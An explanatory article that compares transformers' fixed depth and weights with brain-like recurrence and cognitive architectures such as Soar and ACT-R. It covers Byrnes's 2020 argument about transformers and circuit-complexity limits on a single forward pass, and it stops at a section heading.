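# Can trained transformers become general reasoners? Fixed computation compared with brain-like and modular cognitive architectures

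## What is fixed in a transformer, and what is a cognitive architecture?

A transformer is a kind of artificial neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Essentially all large language models in use today are transformers. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; software then picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. Each run goes through the same stack of layers, and the numbers set in those layers during training normally don't change while the model is in use. By contrast, brains can repeat the same steps as many times as a problem requires, and they keep what they learn. The same is true of many of the programs that cognitive scientists have written to model human thought.

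*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a 2020 post on the web forum LessWrong, made an early and unusually explicit case that the difference matters (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The post listed three suspected deficits. A transformer would need far too many examples to form a new concept and store it permanently, its finite number of layers would limit how long it could search for an answer, and its mere imitation of brain-like processing would break down in odd cases. The author claimed "very low confidence" in all this, and in 2023 added a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with it. But the concerns about layers and storing concepts start from facts about the transformer's design.

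### One token's way through the layers

A program called a tokenizer cuts an unfinished sentence such as "Anna put the milk in the fridge and closed the" into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments, and gives each one an identifying number. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this number selects an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token. From there on, the network handles only vectors. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each vector has 7,168 entries and passes through 61 layers.

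Before the first layer, the vector for the last "the" in the sentence encodes little more than which word it is and its position. Each layer then changes the vector twice.

The attention sublayer comes first, and it is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the standard formulas. At each position the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between position i and position j is

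sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the sublayer's output at position i is the sum of all the values vⱼ in proportion to those weights, multiplied by one more matrix. In a language model j runs only over the current and earlier positions, because the model has to predict what comes later. For the last "the", the weights might be large on "closed" and "fridge", which would bring into this position the information that someone is shutting something with a door. Several such computations, called attention heads, run side by side with different matrices.

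The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately. In its textbook form, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Both sublayers add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. This running sum, which passes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

After the top layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Door" presumably gets a high probability. All of this is one forward pass, which is deterministic. The only randomness is in how the software then picks a token according to the probabilities.

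A pass takes more computation when the context is longer, because the model has to compute scores for each new position against every earlier one. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) calculates that the attention work for one new token rises in proportion to the length of the text so far, and that the total for generating a whole text rises with the square of its length. Engineers have since greatly reduced this growth. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that going from about 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

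Context length does not affect the number of steps that must happen one after another. In V4.1-Flash, the vector that produces the next token goes through 40 layers whether the context is a one-line question or a million tokens of documents, and whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. All the extra work for a long context happens in parallel within each layer. The formal treatment in Kolaitis and Sengupta likewise keeps the number of layers L constant while allowing inputs of any length.

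### Information moves only upward

Since attention gives later positions access to earlier ones, one might think that once the model has worked something out, the result is available to everything that follows. That is only partly true. Layer 10 at a new position can draw on what layers 1 to 9 produced at earlier positions. It cannot draw on what layer 30 produced there, even though that computation finished long ago. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write this as a set. For position t and layer ℓ, the reachable earlier states are

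{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}.

Activations in a transformer pass only from lower layers to higher ones, at the same position or at later positions. A result that first appears at layer 30 therefore remains usable, but only by layers above 30.

Information returns from the top of the stack to the bottom only through the sampled token, which becomes input to the next pass. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) puts the token's capacity at log₂ of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. By comparison, a vector of 7,168 entries at 16 bits each takes up almost 115,000 bits of storage, though much of that may well be redundant.

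Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. No layer needs a top-layer result from an earlier position, so the hardware can process every position of a text at once during training. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction brings no benefit during generation, when tokens come one at a time anyway.

The limits of a fixed number of layers are easiest to see in tasks that require tracking changing values. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) trained small models to follow programs of 100 simple statements, such as "x = 5" or "if x is 4, add 1 to y", and to give the variables' values. Each time a variable changes, its new value becomes available one layer later, and after enough changes there are no layers left. With three variables, a standard four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and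 doubling the layers raised this to only 47.4%. A variant in which every layer could read a shared memory of all layers' earlier results reached 99.1%.

Tirosh and colleagues found much the same with a purer task. Their models had to output the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. A standard two-layer transformer handled series of up to six rearrangements but performed at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the baseline amount of training. A two-layer model that also passed its full output distribution to the next position handled every length in its training range, up to sixteen.

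These networks are tiny, and a two-layer model runs out of layers quickly. A result by Biran and colleagues (2024), which Tirosh and colleagues cite, is more relevant to ordinary language models. It concerns two-step questions such as "Where was the author of this novel born?". Sometimes a model identifies the author in such a late layer that too few layers remain to find the birthplace. When the researchers fed the late result back into an earlier layer, they fixed up to 66% of those failures. In those cases, the model had computed the intermediate answer, but too late for the layers that needed it.

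### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who call a transformer fixed may mean its depth, its weights or its layout. The distinction matters because changing one can leave the other two fixed.

A transformer's fixed depth limits how many sequential steps it can compute per token. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, while V4.1-Flash, a far more capable model from 2026, has 40, so progress since GPT-3 has not simply come from adding layers. The proposed remedies all send the signal through layers more often. When a model writes a chain of thought, every written token starts another pass, so T tokens through L layers allow up to T × L sequential steps. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The feedback designs of Wang and of Tirosh work slightly differently, by widening the return path so that more information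 gets back to the lower layers. Wang and colleagues state that, while a model generates text, their feedback adds no sequential depth beyond what written tokens already provide.

The 2020 discussion under *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* covered whether written steps would be enough. The post's author suspected that a model that had just written down a new idea might use 30 of its 96 layers to recover the idea from the text, leaving too few to build on it. A commenter asked why the remaining 66 would be too few, and whether human working memory has to do something similar. The author agreed that more layers would allow more steps and that recurrence might change the answer entirely. He still expected a limit somewhere, but he had no estimate of how many layers a new concept takes up, so the argument could not go much further.

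Fixed weights concern learning. Training sets the weights, and using the model doesn't change them. The attention weights discussed earlier are different, because the network recomputes them for every input. One commenter on the 2020 post called this recomputation a form of learning, and the author replied that the argument mixed two definitions of the word. A model can pick up a definition from its context and apply it a paragraph later, which researchers call in-context learning. But this changes only the activations, and the change is lost once the text leaves the context. Retrieval and external memory address this loss by putting stored text back into the context when the model needs it, but they don't change the weights. Continual learning updates the weights themselves after deployment.

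The third meaning is a fixed, uniform layout. In the textbook transformer, every layer has the same two sublayers, and no component is dedicated to storing memories or making plans. Current models are less uniform. DeepSeek's are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks and sends each token through a few of them; V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also divides the stack into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, and most prompt tokens skip most of the decoder's computation. It also adds a dedicated memory, a lookup module called Engram with 196 billion parameters. Training fills this memory and the model does not write to it in use, so the layout is less uniform but the weights are still fixed. More ambitious proposals add separate modules for memory or planning, or put the model inside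 a harness, which is software that manages its context, its tools and repeated calls to it. A harness that saves notes to a file also serves as a memory, so the remedies overlap in deployed systems.

### Cognitive architectures are fixed as well

The term "cognitive architecture" comes from cognitive science, where its best-known advocate was Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell complained that the data psychologists had collected were far from enough to determine which of their models was right, and he called for a single set of mechanisms to explain problem solving, memory, learning, perception and language together. A cognitive architecture in his sense is a hypothesis about the fixed structures of a mind and how they work with acquired knowledge and skill to produce intelligent behaviour. It is usually also a running program.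 Two famous examples are ACT-R and Soar, which was Newell's own candidate.

Fixed structure is part of the definition of a cognitive architecture, so it is not in itself a flaw in a transformer. The designer of a cognitive architecture decides once which memories it has, the cycle it uses to select its next action and the rule it uses to learn. Like the number of layers in a transformer, these do not change during a task.

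The contrast is in what the fixed parts permit. A fixed cycle can run ten times or ten thousand times before the system acts, and a fixed learning rule can go on adding knowledge for years. A transformer's stack runs once per token, and its learning rule normally stops when training ends. (Unlimited deliberation was never the ideal, either. Newell's list of what a theory of mind must explain includes operating in real time.)

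### What counts as general reasoning

As a working definition, a system reasons generally to the extent that it can solve problems unlike those in its training, do better on harder problems by using more steps, and learn new concepts and build on them. The last two criteria come from *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, which gives everyday examples. Someone stares at a faulty line of code until they see the mistake. A reader struggles with an unfamiliar idea in physics, finds a way to picture it, and can then use it to understand other things.

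The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. As the 2020 post supposed, brains may search through a large collection of small generative models, each of which predicts some part of the world, but a system could reason generally by other means. The definition also doesn't rule out aids. One commenter observed that people are bad at multiplying matrices in their heads and much better with pencil and paper, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A model should likewise be allowed a scratchpad or a calculator, as long as it is clear whether a result comes from the network alone or from the network plus its tools.

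Whether a transformer can do a task is a question of both expressivity and learnability. Expressivity concerns whether some setting of the weights would make a network of a given shape do the task. Learnability concerns whether training would find such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computing power. Complexity theory can supply proofs that no setting works, and these hold for any amount of training. A proof that some setting works doesn't show that training will find it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the relation between such proofs and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for their field.

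The 2020 post illustrates the gap with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves that DeepMind engineers hand-coded into AlphaZero, their game-playing system. A recurrent network can in principle emulate any algorithm, including this one. But the author doubted that training would ever produce such an emulation, and guessed that it might be a million times less efficient than the hand-written version.

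That figure was a guess, but Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of gap. A finished model can't simply use their wider return path, because it has not learned to handle that input. They therefore trained models with one billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary passes and passes with feedback. In the model trained with at most two passes in a row, the feedback became unstable as soon as it ran longer, but in the model that had three passes in 3% of its training batches, it stayed stable for a thousand passes. Both models had the same architecture, and so the same expressivity.

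## How do brains and designed cognitive architectures differ from a transformer?

When Soar, the program Newell offered as his candidate for a unified theory of the mind, lacks the knowledge to make a decision, it takes more steps to reach one and then stores the outcome permanently. The transformer's design includes neither feature. Soar dates from the early 1980s and is still in use, as John Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

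### One decision in Soar

A program written in Soar, called an agent, keeps its current sensor data, goals and intermediate results in working memory. Its procedural memory stores skills as if-then rules that test and change working memory. The agent chooses among operators, which are actions such as moving forward, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and carry them out.

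Suppose a robot has to reach a room several doors away. The decision cycle starts by copying new sensor data and any retrieved memories into working memory. Then all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some add detail to the description of the situation, some propose operators (here, one for each adjoining room), and others create preferences, such as ranking one operator above another or rejecting an operator. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry it out, commands go to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

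So far, a cycle resembles a forward pass, since both process information in parallel and end in a single choice. But if the robot has no rules for comparing the adjoining rooms, the selection procedure finds a tie and Soar registers an impasse. Soar also registers an impasse if no rule proposes an operator, or if the selected operator has no rules to carry it out. A transformer has no built-in signal of this kind. Softmax gives every token a probability, whether or not the model has learned anything relevant, and the software picks one. A model can learn to write that it is unsure, but it generates those tokens in the same way as any others.

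Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a temporary workspace from which the agent can still see the original situation. The same decision cycle then runs in the substate to find out which operator is best. The robot can simulate entering each room, check how close that would bring it to its destination, and simulate further moves from there. If it gets stuck again, another substate opens inside the first. Soar therefore needs no planning module, because look-ahead search arises from the ordinary cycle. The search ends when a new preference breaks the tie. It can also end early if a change in the surroundings settles the choice, or if the agent is short of time and picks an operator at random.

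Soar then learns from the episode through chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find the facts in the original situation that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. When a matching situation next arises, the rule fires immediately, which avoids the impasse and shortens the choice from many cycles to part of one.

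A deployed transformer with fixed weights has no counterpart to this step. It may reach a conclusion over several hundred tokens, but in a new context it has to work the conclusion out again. However, chunking only compiles reasoning that the agent could already do with its existing rules and memories, so it mostly makes the agent faster. It also works only where the reasoning would give the same result every time, which rules out decisions that depend on numerical preferences.

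Soar adjusts those numerical preferences by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. It also has an episodic memory, which stores a snapshot of the main state after every decision, and a semantic memory for facts that the agent can add to at any time.

### ACT-R and its bottlenecks

Soar's builders mainly want capable agents, while ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, is mainly a model of people. Its users compare it with human reaction times and brain scans. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues describe the 2004 version, which has a visual module for identifying objects, a manual module for controlling the hands, a declarative module for retrieving memories and a goal module for tracking intentions. The modules work in parallel, but the rest of the system can access only each module's buffer,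 which holds a single item. For instance, the visual module processes the whole scene, but its buffer contains only the object the person is attending to.

A central system compares its rules with the buffers, fires exactly one rule and updates the buffers. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Anderson and colleagues associate the goal and retrieval buffers with two areas of the prefrontal cortex and suppose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select the rule. Each cycle would then run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and the thalamus back to the cortex.

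These bottlenecks let the theory predict when two tasks will interfere. In an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, people took an average of 445 milliseconds to name the pitch of a tone aloud and 279 to indicate the position of a signal by hand when they did the tasks separately. When they did both at once, the times were 456 and 283 milliseconds, so the tasks barely interfered. The ACT-R model reproduces this because hearing the tone takes longer than seeing the position, so the two tasks need the central rule system at different moments. The modellers already knew the result, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but it shows how a system that fires one rule at a time can appear to do two things at once.

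ACT-R retrieves memories in a way that resembles a transformer's attention. A rule supplies a partial description, and the declarative module scores each stored item by how well it matches, how recently and often the system has used it, and how closely it relates to the current context. The module usually returns the highest-scoring item, but *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) also describes a mode that returns a weighted average of all the matching items, much as an attention head does with its values. However, ACT-R searches a long-term memory, to which it adds an item whenever it clears a buffer, while attention can search only what is in the context.

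ACT-R also turns practice into new rules by merging two rules that fire one after the other. A merged rule starts with a low rating and takes over only after the system has learned it repeatedly. Soar uses a new rule immediately, but Laird reports that his group had to require repetition to make Soar closely match human skill learning. Instant, permanent learning from one episode is therefore not a good description of how people acquire skills.

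### A shared scheme, and LeCun's version

*A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, describes what such architectures have in common. Its model, which supporters now call the Common Model of Cognition, has five components: perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and motor control. Nearly all communication between them goes through working memory. Learning adds to the two long-term memories and tunes them, but it can't change the components or their connections. Procedural memory selects one action on each cycle, and complex thought consists of many cycles in a row, without separate modules for planning, language or reflection.

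It is unclear how much this agreement proves. Bello and Bringsjord's *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* questions the standard of evidence behind the claim that architectures have converged. The scheme grew out of similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third system, Sigma, and the three researchers who proposed it come from those same projects. All three systems also continue Newell's programme, so some of their similarities may come from that shared origin.

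Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a similar division of labour in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a short-term memory stores it. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts their consequences, and a cost module rates the predicted outcomes using both built-in drives and a trained critic. A configurator sets up the other modules for the current task. The actor revises its plan until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first step or steps, and plans again.

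Much of LeCun's design has a parallel in Soar. It has a fast mode, in which the actor responds directly to what it perceives, and a slow mode that searches with the world model. The results of slow planning can train the fast mode, as in Soar's chunking but with gradient descent in place of rules. A large difference is that LeCun wanted the world model to learn from observation, mostly of video, whereas Soar's builders write much of its initial knowledge themselves. LeCun's paper was a plan with no working version of the whole system, so it is evidence of what a prominent researcher thought was missing, but not that his remedy works.

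### What designed architectures have achieved

Soar's largest agent, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules. In the 1990s it flew simulated aircraft on every type of mission that US tactical air forces carry out, changing its plans in flight and communicating in standard military language. Other Soar agents have controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some have run without interruption for 30 days. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items without becoming too slow for real-time use.

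Rosie is the agent closest to general learning. A human teacher explains a task in simple English, and Rosie learns it from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including Sudoku and tic-tac-toe, learning the goal, legal moves and special vocabulary of each. It has also learned to make deliveries on a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

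These systems do learn after deployment, but only within narrow limits. Rosie can't handle unrestricted language, makes little progress without a teacher, and can't form new abstract concepts on its own. Laird rates Soar on fifteen capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs, and gives it eight "yes" ratings, five "partial" and two "no", the last for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He cautions that demonstrating an ability once doesn't show that it is broad enough, so many of the "yes" ratings may deserve to be "partial", and he writes that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

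Soar has flexible running time, several memories and permanent learning, but it is still not a general reasoner. Whatever a transformer loses by lacking these features, they don't produce generality by themselves. Language models have almost the opposite strengths, because training on huge amounts of text gives them broad knowledge and unrestricted language, which Soar lacks. Some researchers now try to combine the two. *NL2GenSym* (2025), for example, uses language models to turn ordinary language into rules for Soar.

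### Loops in the brain, and how to unroll them

The brain's visual areas have many connections that run backwards or sideways as well as forwards. Recognising an object takes only a fraction of a second, so it is less obvious that people need these connections to do it. Tim Kietzmann and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Recurrence Is Required to Capture the Representational Dynamics of the Human Visual System*. They recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains as they looked at pictures, and tracked how the responses to different pictures diverged over time in several visual areas. During the first 300 milliseconds, the patterns changed considerably, and distinctions between categories of object spread through the areas in both directions. The researchers then trained artificial networks to reproduce these changes. Recurrent networks, in which signals can return to earlier or the same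 layers, did clearly better than feed-forward networks with the same number of parameters.

This is good evidence that the visual system uses its loops even for quick recognition. It doesn't show that the loops compute anything that a deeper network without loops could not. Ruben van Bergen and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) take up that question in *Going in Circles Is the Way Forward*. Consider a simple recurrent network with input x, whose state h changes at each step according to

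hₜ₊₁ = f(W hₜ + U x).

A recurrent network that runs for T steps is equivalent to a feed-forward network with T layers, each of which uses the same matrices W and U and receives x. The two networks produce exactly the same output. So for any fixed number of steps, a sufficiently deep feed-forward network can do every task the recurrent network can. The reverse also holds, because a feed-forward network is a recurrent one whose backward and sideways connections are all zero.

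What remains of the contrast is still important. A recurrent network can run for ten steps on an easy input and a thousand on a hard one, while the unrolled version has its T built in. (More steps don't automatically help, as the unstable feedback model of Wang and colleagues showed.)

Recurrence also saves parameters. With 1,000 units, W has a million entries. A hundred recurrent steps reuse the same million, but a hundred ordinary layers have a hundred million weights, and training has to set them all. This matters a great deal for a brain, because it would have to grow new neurons for each extra layer. A computer can run all the layers on the same chip, so the extra layers mainly require more memory, and a hundred layers take about as long to run as a hundred recurrent steps.

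Reuse also helps with two-step questions like those of Biran and colleagues, where the author's name can emerge only after the layers that store the birthplace. A recurrent network would pass the name through those layers again, while an ordinary transformer would have to learn the same fact a second time in a higher layer.

The number of sequential steps alone is a poor guide to whether brains or transformers have the advantage. At 50 milliseconds per cycle, ten seconds of human thought would be 200 ACT-R cycles, though each cycle includes many neural steps. Two hundred cycles is more than the 96 layers of GPT-3, but far fewer than the layers a signal passes through while a model writes a page of text.

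### The 2020 case for search over generative models

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes suspected that the basic operations of neural networks, such as matrix multiplication, aren't enough for an efficient version of human intelligence, though he called the question open. His doubts about transformers in particular depend on a theory that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains a huge collection of small generative models that predict sensory input or which other models will be active. In this theory, understanding something means finding the combination of models that predicts it best.

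His simplest example is a program that recognises handwritten digits. It has one generative model for each digit and checks which of the ten best accounts for the image, rather than learning to go straight from image to label. Its mistakes reportedly resemble human ones. The brain can also combine its models. "Purple" and "jar" make compatible predictions, so they can combine into a purple jar, but "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so they can't both hold. Planning works in the same way. To get a book into a nearly full bag, a person searches for a combination of movements and rearrangements that gets the book inside without tearing anything.

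Byrnes gave several reasons why general intelligence might need this kind of search. Its results can improve with time, as when someone stares at a scene for a minute and suddenly sees a camouflaged animal. Generative models may also be simpler to learn than models that work in reverse. For example, learning what happens when one differentiates both sides of an equation is fairly easy, but learning to go directly from any theorem to the first step of its proof is much harder. Finally, a person can learn a new concept from a single good explanation, because new concepts are mostly combinations of old ones and must fit with everything else the person believes.

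He then proposed that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this search. A layer might correspond to one round of messages between the models, so that 96 layers would allow a fairly long exchange. This was partly a compliment, since he believed that GPT-3 had acquired human-like concepts and could combine them in a human-like way. But he expected the imitation to fall short of the original in three respects:

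- **New concepts.** A transformer could learn a concept from many texts that use it, but probably not from one good explanation in its training data. Its activations adapt quickly to what it reads, which Byrnes thought would take it only a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas.
- **Length of search.** If the layers reproduce, say, the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, the model can't continue for another minute when the problem is hard.
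- **Unfamiliar cases.** A system built to search will always search, but a network trained to imitate the search may do something else outside the range of its training data. Byrnes was especially unsure about this one.

The argument depends on the theory of the neocortex, for which the post offers plausible examples more than evidence. Byrnes admitted in the discussion that ten separate digit models don't scale up to the real world. Scaling up would require an efficient way to find the right combination among astronomically many, and he could point only to early research on this. He was so unsure of it all that he almost deleted the post. Despite his 2023 notice, he kept the general conclusion. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he still expected superhuman AI to come from a different, more brain-like kind of learning algorithm, not from larger language models.

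### The replies

The sharpest exchange was about tree search, which the post had used as an example of something neural networks can do only with an exorbitant amount of computation. One commenter objected that researchers had already built networks that learn to plan over a tree internally, and that AlphaZero's network plays strongly even without its search. He thought a larger network could make up for the missing search with perhaps ten to a thousand times more computation. Byrnes narrowed his claim to say that any given architecture will be very inefficient at some kinds of processing. Another commenter defended the original example with a DeepMind study of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. As he read it, removing the search from a version trained on small Go boards left it weaker than a program of strong amateur level. The two positions are compatible because, as with unrolling, a bigger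 network and more training can replace search at the time of use, and the disagreement is about how much extra computation that takes.

Others thought Byrnes had underrated attention, whose weights depend on the input. Byrnes said he hadn't thought of this as a distinguishing feature of transformers, and agreed that it seemed important for widening the range of possible calculations. Another commenter said brain circuits don't obviously contain many important operations that transformers lack.

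One respondent predicted that the first AGI would contain a GPT-like module as a critical part of a larger system, as AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search procedure. Byrnes thought this possible but noted that new methods sometimes replace old ones entirely, as with GPT-3, which contains no remnants of the recurrent language models that preceded it. He also said he would not be shocked if someone closed the gaps by adding a memory, a tree search or more recurrence to a transformer.

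The most direct objection to the limit on layers was that GPT-3 sometimes solved a problem by talking it through after failing to answer it immediately. Byrnes conceded that this helps "definitely to some extent", but he didn't think it would let a model build new ideas on top of other new ideas. Inventing a device might take 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who has already absorbed the earlier ones. People manage this because each insight becomes part of their permanent knowledge. He argued that a model would likewise have to move its insights from its activations into its weights before it could build on them effectively. He imagined a human partner who would recognise a promising idea in the model's output, write 20 paragraphs using it, train the model on them, and repeat the process.

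The number of insights may be less of a problem than this suggests. After a model writes an idea down, its layers process that passage once, and later positions can reuse the results. But information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so if recovering an idea from the text takes 30 layers, only the layers above those can use it. A model could therefore in principle chain 500 written insights, as long as no single step has to combine several ideas that each take most of the layers to recover.

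Soar tests the other half of the argument because chunking moves results into permanent memory. That did not enable Rosie to form new abstract concepts by itself. A chunk stores a conclusion that the existing rules could already reach, but Byrnes meant concepts that make new conclusions possible. Permanent storage is therefore not sufficient for the kind of learning he described. Whether it is necessary depends on how much a model can do with ideas that exist only in its context, and the participants in 2020 had little evidence about this beyond anecdotes about GPT-3.

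## What can a single pass provably not compute?

Byrnes suspected that 96 layers are too few for a long search, but he had no estimate of how much searching they can do. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, can provide an estimate for some problems. Its results about transformers concern a single forward pass, before the model has produced any output.

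### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone calls out a list of shuffles, such as "swap the first and third" and then "swap the third and fifth". The task is to work out where each cup ends up.

Applying n shuffles in order takes n steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. A group of helpers can do it faster, because any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. The two swaps above, for example, together move the first cup to the fifth place, the third cup to the first and the fifth cup to the third. If the list has 1,024 shuffles, 512 helpers can each combine one neighbouring pair. That leaves 512 shuffles, then 256, and after ten rounds only one remains. In general the method takes log₂(n) rounds, so a million shuffles need only 20. The helpers still make 1,023 combinations in total, as many as one person combining the shuffles in order, but they make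 many of them at the same time.

Each helper's job is small. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so there are 120 possible shuffles, and a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every pair of shuffles.

A transformer layer could do what the helpers do. Attention brings two shuffles together, and the feed-forward sublayer looks up their combination. But the list can be any length, while the model's fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of rounds. The model will therefore fail on a long enough list unless some method can handle the whole list in a constant number of rounds.

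Easier problems have such tricks. A light switch's final state depends only on whether it was flipped an odd number of times, and attention can count flips at all positions at once. The four-cup problem has a less obvious trick, which breaks it into a fixed number of counting stages. Nobody has found a trick for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

### Threshold circuits

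Theorists use circuits to make "a constant number of rounds" precise. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

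AC0 is the class of circuit families whose depth stays constant as n grows, whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and whose gates are NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding threshold gates instead, which output 1 if at least k inputs are 1, gives the same class. No AC0 family can compute majority, so TC0 is strictly larger.

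TC0 circuits can add n numbers of n bits each, and can even multiply them all together. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that a constant-depth transformer can't do. That can't follow from the circuit results, because addition lies well inside TC0. If a model adds badly in a single pass, the cause must be something other than the TC0 limit, such as its training.

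### Fitting a transformer into a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a TC0 circuit family can simulate any transformer with a constant number of layers and limited precision. Limited precision means that, for an input of n tokens, the vector at each position takes up at most c·log₂(n) bits, where c is a constant. A vector of this size can store a pointer to any position, but not the whole input.

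The proof depends on a simple count. A string of c·log₂(n) bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can contain a complete table for any function of it, with one AND gate per value and OR gates to read off the answer. Such a table has polynomial size and a depth of 3, however complicated the function is. The circuit then imitates a layer as follows:

1. A table gives the attention score for every pair of positions, all in parallel.
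2. Threshold gates add up the scores at each position, at some constant depth s.
3. A second table multiplies each vector by its share of the attention.
4. Threshold gates add up the results, again at depth s.
5. A third table carries out the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward sublayer.

One layer therefore takes a depth of 9 + 2s. With one more table for the embeddings, L layers take

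3 + (9 + 2s)·L,

which doesn't depend on n.

The tables would be absurdly large for a real model. One vector in DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes almost 115,000 bits, so c would be more than 5,000 with a million tokens of context, and a table would need about 2^115,000 entries. A circuit that followed the network's actual arithmetic would be far smaller, but the proof only requires c to stay the same as n grows.

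Earlier proofs covered only simplified attention. This one also applies to the softmax attention of real models, because the table of scores can hold any function. Kolaitis and Sengupta set out how the result depends on attention and precision. If each head attends to exactly one position, the transformer stays within AC0 at any precision. With softmax, it stays within AC0 if the number of bits is constant, and within TC0 if the number of bits grows with log n. The two softmax bounds are essentially tight, because transformers whose vectors may also grow polynomially with n can solve every problem in the corresponding class.

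Real hardware stores each number in a constant number of bits, often 16, so assuming growing precision is generous and makes an impossibility result stronger. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more limited transformers are with fixed floating-point precision. Once a sum is large enough, adding another small number doesn't change it, so the network can't distinguish between counts above some cap. The paper's models can check that a text contains exactly five a's, but not that it contains more a's than b's. However, these models have both an encoder and a decoder and no information about token positions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to today's language models.

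The proof also has to restrict how the circuits are chosen. If one could freely choose a circuit for each input length, a family of circuits could have the answers to problems that no program can solve built into it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore show that a single program with very little memory can print the right circuit for every input length, a condition called uniformity.

They call the underlying idea the parallelism tradeoff. The transformer is easy to train at scale because it does so much in parallel, and they speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They also suggest that these limits might help training by narrowing its search, though they have no evidence of that.

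### The conjecture behind the word "provably"

The pairing method for cups belongs to a class called NC1, where circuit depth can grow with log n but each gate has only a few inputs. NC1 contains TC0. Barrington's 1989 theorem implies that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple translation can turn any problem in the class into a list of shuffles. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five cups, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

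Hardly anyone believes that TC0 and NC1 are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has even proved unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. The claim that a constant-depth transformer can't track five cups therefore assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Other impossibility results depend on similar conjectures. The result for solving systems of linear equations assumes only that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which is a weaker and so even safer assumption.

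At least one result about layers does not depend on such a condition. It concerns decoders, which are transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in current language models. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that decoders with L layers are strictly weaker than decoders with L + 1 layers at applying functions one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that comparable proofs for transformers without the attention restriction would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

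### From cups to code, graphs and nested questions

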